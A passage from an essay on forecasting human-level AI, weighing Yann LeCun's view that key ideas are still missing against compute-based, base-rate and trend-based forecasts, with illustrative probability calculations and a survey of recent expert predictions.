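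Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once suggested a test that would suit both sides, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. If robots trained by imitation and reinforcement learning could do that and most other chores as reliably as an adult, LeCun's premise would fail even by his own standard, however many hours of data they had needed. If they succeeded only after developers gave them a world model that predicts abstract summaries, he would be largely right. If companies collected ten times as much robot data and the failure rate in new homes barely fell, that would be evidence against his critics.

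## What the disagreement does to forecasts

Anyone who thinks principles are missing and wants to forecast when human-level AI will arrive has to guess how many ideas are missing, how long each will take to find, and how long it will then take to build a working system. Of these, LeCun has said most about the number of ideas, mainly that nobody knows what it is. People who think known methods are enough put the number at zero, so their forecasts depend on computing power, data and engineering.

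### LeCun's own dates

In 2019 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun what it would take to build the AI in the film *Her*, a voice assistant that a man falls in love with. In the clip *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, LeCun replied that researchers have mountains to climb, and that they can see the first one but don't know whether there are 50 more behind it. He said the first was self-supervised learning from watching the world, as babies do.

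LeCun thought hidden obstacles explained why earlier researchers had been so wrong about dates. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which searched possible sequences of steps for one that led to a solution. For most interesting problems the number of sequences grows exponentially, so the program was no use for them. This obstacle had been hidden behind the first one. In 1965 Simon was still predicting that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

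LeCun has since given several dates for different things, though he would not name one in the 2022 post that Choe reproduced. In March 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he listed what was left to do, including learning from video, memory, reasoning and planning at several levels, and said that getting it all to work together would take at least a decade. TechCrunch's *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024) reported on a talk he gave at the Hudson Forum that October. In January 2025, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he forecast a new kind of AI architecture. He returned to human-level AI that December on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, in *EP20* (2025), where he argued that the hardest part is reaching the intelligence of a dog.

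| Date | What LeCun was forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Human-level AI | No date; one mountain in view, perhaps 50 behind it |
| May 2022 | Human-level AI | "we can't predict how long" |
| March 2024 | A full system that learns, remembers, reasons and plans as people do | "at least a decade and probably much more" |
| October 2024 | Human-level AI | "years to decades" |
| October 2024 | Getting his world-model design to work | Years, "if not a decade" |
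| January 2025 | A new paradigm for AI architectures | 3 to 5 years |
| December 2025 | Something close to human intelligence, or at least a dog's | 5 to 10 years at best; 20 or more if there is an obstacle nobody has seen |
| March 2026 | Fully autonomous learning systems of broad scope | "probably decades" |

LeCun's forecasts have changed less than the table suggests, because most of them are for different things. The shortest is for a new architecture, which need not be close to human level. The longest, which he shares with his co-authors Dupoux and Malik, is for machines that manage their own learning. In March 2024, the earliest date he allowed for human-level AI was 2034. By December 2025, his best case was about 2030 to 2035. His earliest date is now a few years sooner, but he still gives no latest date.

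Reports from 2026 do little to change this. In the spring, LeCun told Axios that human-level AI was not coming any time soon, according to a paraphrase in Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). *The LLM Revolution Is Over, Physical AI Is Coming*, an unsigned summary of a talk he gave at Davos in January, says he predicted it within ten years but doesn't quote him saying so. He may have been describing the best case again.

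In his 2022 post, LeCun said he didn't know how many obstacles remained and declined to give a date, but he also predicted that the solution is "not just around the corner". These positions are in some tension, because someone who really had no idea how long it would take would have to give short waits some probability too. LeCun's best answer is that he can see a few obstacles, which set a minimum, but can't see the rest, so he sets no maximum. The minimum depends on how well he judges the obstacles he can see. In January 2025 he listed reasoning and complex planning among the things LLMs could not do. Twenty months later LLM-based agents had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so he had overestimated at least part of the difficulty he could see.

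He also denies that human-level AI will arrive on a particular day. He told Fridman in 2024 that it is "not going to be an event", and that machines about as smart as a cat or a parrot will come first. If so, much of the argument over dates is about which stage of gradual progress counts as human-level. His remark about dogs complicates this. If reaching a dog's intelligence is the hard part, a long period with little to show could end quite quickly, and we can infer less than one might think from today's lack of dog-level AI about how far such AI would be from human level.

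The forecast of a new paradigm is due first, between January 2028 and January 2030. LLMs still lead in most paid uses of AI, but it is too early to count that against the forecast.

### Cotra: when can somebody afford it?

For several years the most influential forecasts started from computing power. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, asked when a company or government would be able to pay for the training of "transformative AI". By this she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. What a project can afford is

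effective computation = money × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Cotra projected each factor forward. Suppose, using round numbers close to hers, that chips halve in price every two and a half years, algorithms come to need half as much computation in the same time, and spending doubles every two years. Over a decade, effective computation grows by a factor of 2^4 × 2^4 × 2^5, or about 8,000.

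It is hard to know how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. Her lowest estimate was the computation a brain performs while growing up, which is 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for 10^9 seconds). Her highest was the computation all nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Between these were one estimate based on the size of the genome and three based on how much data a network about as large as a brain might need. She weighted each estimate and reserved 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough. This gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Two years later, after seeing how fast language models were improving, she moved that date to 2040.

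Cotra's forecast accounts for new ideas in two ways. It treats ordinary ideas as part of the gain from better algorithms, which it assumes grows smoothly. For bigger ideas, Cotra mostly assumed that researchers would know what to train by the time somebody could afford the training run. She accepted that other bottlenecks might cause delay, but thought other routes might be quicker, and treated the two effects as roughly cancelling out.

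LeCun's claim is an objection to that assumption. If researchers have the wrong objective, no amount of computation is enough, as with the network that predicts a grey ball however long it trains. When somebody finds the right objective, the requirement drops all at once. Neither case fits a curve in which the requirement halves every few years. LeCun's hardware calculation in 2016 was a small version of the one behind Cotra's lowest estimate, but he declined to treat the result as a date for human-level AI.

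Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an unknown method would use. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had reasoned in a similar way in 1988 and arrived at about 2010. Yet Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, so doubting the anchors doesn't by itself imply a later date.

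Cotra's assumption also has some support, because ideas often follow increases in computing power. Convolutional networks, for example, took over image recognition more than 20 years after LeCun developed them, and only when graphics chips had become fast and cheap. Researchers with more computing power can try more ideas and notice that an old one works.

### Davidson: how long have people been failing?

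Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, tried leaving out nearly everything anyone knows about the technology. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) he treated AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as a research goal like any other. Researchers have pursued it since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and haven't reached it. Suppose each year brings the same chance of success, and nobody knows what that chance is. Davidson looked at other ambitious research goals to choose a starting guess, and one of his central values was 1 in 300 for the first year. Every year of failure then lowers the estimate:

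chance of success next year = 1 / (300 + years of failure)

After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, it stands at 1 in 364. The chance of waiting another m years without success is

(299 + 64) / (299 + 64 + m)

For the 16 years to 2036, this gives a 96% chance of failure (363/379) and a 4% chance of success. Davidson preferred to count effort instead of years, because a year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computers than one in 1960, and so more attempts. His central estimate on that basis was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

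Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb Scott Alexander uses, is the same formula without the 299. Applied to the same 64 years, it gives a 20% chance by 2036 instead of 4%. The difference comes entirely from the starting guess, which has little evidence to support it.

Davidson's approach suits LeCun's picture in one way, because it is meant for forecasters who can't see what obstacles lie ahead. It doesn't suit it in another, because the formula treats success as a single event that could have happened in any year since 1957. If several discoveries must come first, the early failures were nearly certain and are very weak evidence about the rate of success. The formula also ignores partial success, so a year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis would count as a failure, just as 1974 does. Davidson knew how much he had left out, and offered the numbers as a starting point before looking at the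 evidence.

### What forecasters use instead

Forecasters now rely much more on measured trends. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and then found the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and for the best model of March 2025 it was about an hour:

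task length = 1 hour × 2^(months since March 2025 / 7)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings of one hour. Under the formula, those doublings take 52 months, which gives a date in the middle of 2029. More recent models had been improving faster than the long-run trend, so the date could well be earlier.

Forecasters also now try to model AI speeding up its own development. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models AI taking over one research task after another, with each step making the next come sooner. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, combines both methods.

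A trend line doesn't explicitly account for missing ideas. But the years since 2019 include the discovery that reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches models to reason, so anyone who extends the line is assuming that equally important ideas will keep arriving as often as they have. LeCun can also object that the line measures software tasks with clear success conditions, the kind of work on which he has least reason to expect models to struggle.

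### An illustration: waiting for k ideas

The following calculation uses made-up numbers to show how a belief about missing ideas becomes a probability. It isn't a forecast. Suppose that k ideas are missing, that they have to arrive one after another, and that researchers find one every five years on average, at unpredictable moments. In ten years they should then find m = 2 on average. The chance that they find at least k is

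1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

For k = 3 the bracket is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and e^(−2) is 0.135, so the answer is 1 − 0.68, or 32%. If research goes twice as fast, m is 4.

| Ideas missing | Chance of all within ten years | The same, if research goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% |

One new idea every five years roughly fits recent history. AlexNet came in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, an average of six years apart, though a different list would give a different rate. At one every five years, three ideas would take 15 years on average and five would take 25, so LeCun's "probably decades" is about what you would expect from someone who thinks five more are needed.

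Hardly anyone is certain that something is missing, however. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that nothing is missing and human-level AI arrives within the decade, and a 50% chance that three breakthroughs are needed (k = 3) and come at the original rate. The second case gives a 32% chance of human-level AI within the decade, so the overall chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32, or 66%. This person thinks LeCun is as likely as not to be right, but still expects human-level AI within ten years.

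LeCun says that nobody knows k. If it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, the average is still 3, but the chance of finishing within ten years rises from 32% to 40%, because low values of k raise the chance more than high values reduce it. If we then allow a 10% chance that there are 50 mountains, as he suggests, the average wait rises from 15 years to more than 38, but the chance of finishing within ten years falls only to 36%. That possibility therefore makes very little difference to whether anyone should prepare for an early date.

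Other assumptions matter as much as k. If separate groups can look for the three ideas at the same time, and each idea takes five years on average, the chance of finding all three within ten years is 0.86³, or about 65%. That is twice the 32% chance when the ideas must be found in order. If turning the last idea into a finished system takes two years, only eight are left for finding all three, and the 32% falls to 22%.

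LeCun's own recollections of that delay vary too widely to be a clear guide. In the conversation with Manyika he said that it can take five to thirty years to get from a paper to a new industry, as it did with deep learning. But he also recalled that almost every speech recogniser on mobile phones was using neural networks within 18 months of the first papers showing that they helped. Perhaps most of the delay comes from persuading people that an idea works, which may take less time now that several rich companies are looking for the next idea.

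### If AI does the research

Doubling the speed of research has a large effect in the table, so it matters whether AI can do it. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested one of the skills involved, choosing which experiments to run. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while the same coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43% as much computing power for its experiments.

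Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it grows about tenfold in ten months, so the best model at the start would have been less than a quarter as efficient as the best human. In less than a year, models went from well below the best expert to well above at a skill that many people had expected to stay human for a long time.

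An AI system has also sped up the training of its successors in real work, though only slightly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones, had rewritten part of the software that trains Gemini and cut the training time by 1%.

People's impressions of how much AI helps them are less reliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a controlled trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the result is little evidence about today's. It is still a reason to prefer something like TasteVal to a survey of how productive researchers feel.

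The main doubt concerns experiments. An AI can write code in minutes, but a training run that takes a month still takes a month. The overall gain is

speed-up = 1 / (share of time on experiments / their speed-up + share on the rest / its speed-up)

If researchers spend 40% of their time waiting for experiments and AI does everything else ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times. Even if everything else took no time, the speedup could not exceed 2.5 times. TasteVal therefore matters more than another coding test. If better choices cut the experimenting needed by a factor of 2.3, waiting falls from 40% to about 17% of the original total, and the overall speedup rises to about 4.3 times.

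That step assumes a lot. Somebody else chose the eight problems, and they were small enough for two dozen people to attempt. Some ideas show their value only in very large training runs, which nobody can repeat often. Finding LeCun's missing principles, if they exist, may also require a different kind of taste from the one Jaffe and Sherburn measured. Researchers who excel at improving a known approach aren't always the ones who see that it should be dropped. AI systems that learned from the existing literature may have the same limitation, although Claude's step in the Riemann proof makes it harder to argue that they can't have surprising ideas.

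LeCun told Manyika that AI will be a tool for scientists "for a long time", and compared the relationship to that between a PhD student and an adviser. He said people will tell AI systems what to work on, even if the systems are better at solving the problems. This is a view about who directs research, and it doesn't imply anything about speed. Research might go quickly if an adviser had 10,000 tireless students. LeCun does expect some automation in fields where a system can run for a long time and judge whether its results are interesting.

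In the same conversation, LeCun called it "complete BS" that ten people working in secret could produce human-level AI within a few years, because a problem that hard needs the whole scientific community. He had good historical grounds for this, but his argument assumes that the number of people limits the number of ideas. The effort that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used few people and thousands of agents, and took less than four days.

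### The dates people give now

Some of the earliest dates come from Google DeepMind. Its co-founder Shane Legg now gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He calls the figure provisional and defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. Legg has given 2028 roughly even odds for well over a decade, since before deep learning took off. He reached that estimate largely by extrapolating computing power, and it is one of the forecasts of that type that have held up well so far.

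According to Fortune, Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. By October he expected it within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity. That is a much higher standard than Legg's, since most people could not meet it.

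Forecasters outside the companies predict much later dates. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, polled AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. It asked them about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

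| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg (November 2026) | An agent with typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| LeCun (December 2025) | Something close to human intelligence | 5 to 10 years at best, perhaps 20 or more |
| Median superforecaster (spring 2026) | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
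| Median expert (spring 2026) | The same | 2050, if this century |

LeCun's best case starts only a year or two after the date Hassabis gives, and it is more optimistic than the median expert's forecast. The two disagree about how late human-level AI could arrive if progress goes badly.

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. "Every occupation" is a demanding standard, because a single profession that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date. In an earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The answers should be close, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.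 A 69-year difference from a one-word change is a reason to be cautious about treating these dates as measurements.

Few surveys include a direct question about whether scaling is enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, released one that did in early 2025, and Fortune (2025) presented it as support for LeCun. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question doesn't separate people who expect a new principle of learning from people who expect a run of useful inventions like those of the past few years. It also doesn't cover timing, so the majority could include people who think scaling will fail but expect a new idea to turn up next year. And the respondents answered before reasoning models had shown most of what they could do.

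### How forecasts have done so far

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he was also badly wrong about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% in September.

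Company leaders' forecasts have been too optimistic. For example, according to Fortune, Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. With a month left, AI writes much of the world's code, but there are still many developers.

Todd's scores are a reason to make the Forecasting Research Institute's dates earlier. The groups whose median answers were 2047 and 2050 are made up of much the same kinds of people as those who had just underestimated a year and a half of progress, and they answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. How much earlier the dates should be is less clear, because someone can underestimate next year's test scores and still be about right on when the last occupation will be automated.

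The FrontierMath scores count against LeCun's earlier claim that LLMs could not really reason, because anyone who relied on it to predict the results would have done worse than Todd. The scores are little evidence for or against his main claim. Revenue and mathematics scores measure how fast AI is improving at things it can already learn to do, and LeCun's main claim is about things he thinks it can't learn with present methods, such as picking up a physical skill in a few hours or deciding for itself what to study.

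We can't infer from the scores how many ideas were missing either. In the illustration above, progress would be fast if k were zero, but also if k were three and researchers were finding ideas unusually quickly. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case, because the companies publish so little about how they train their best models. If nothing is missing, progress should spread to robots and to learning on the job as companies spend more on them. But if researchers have been finding missing ideas quickly, further progress depends on finding the next one, and it could stop for years without warning.
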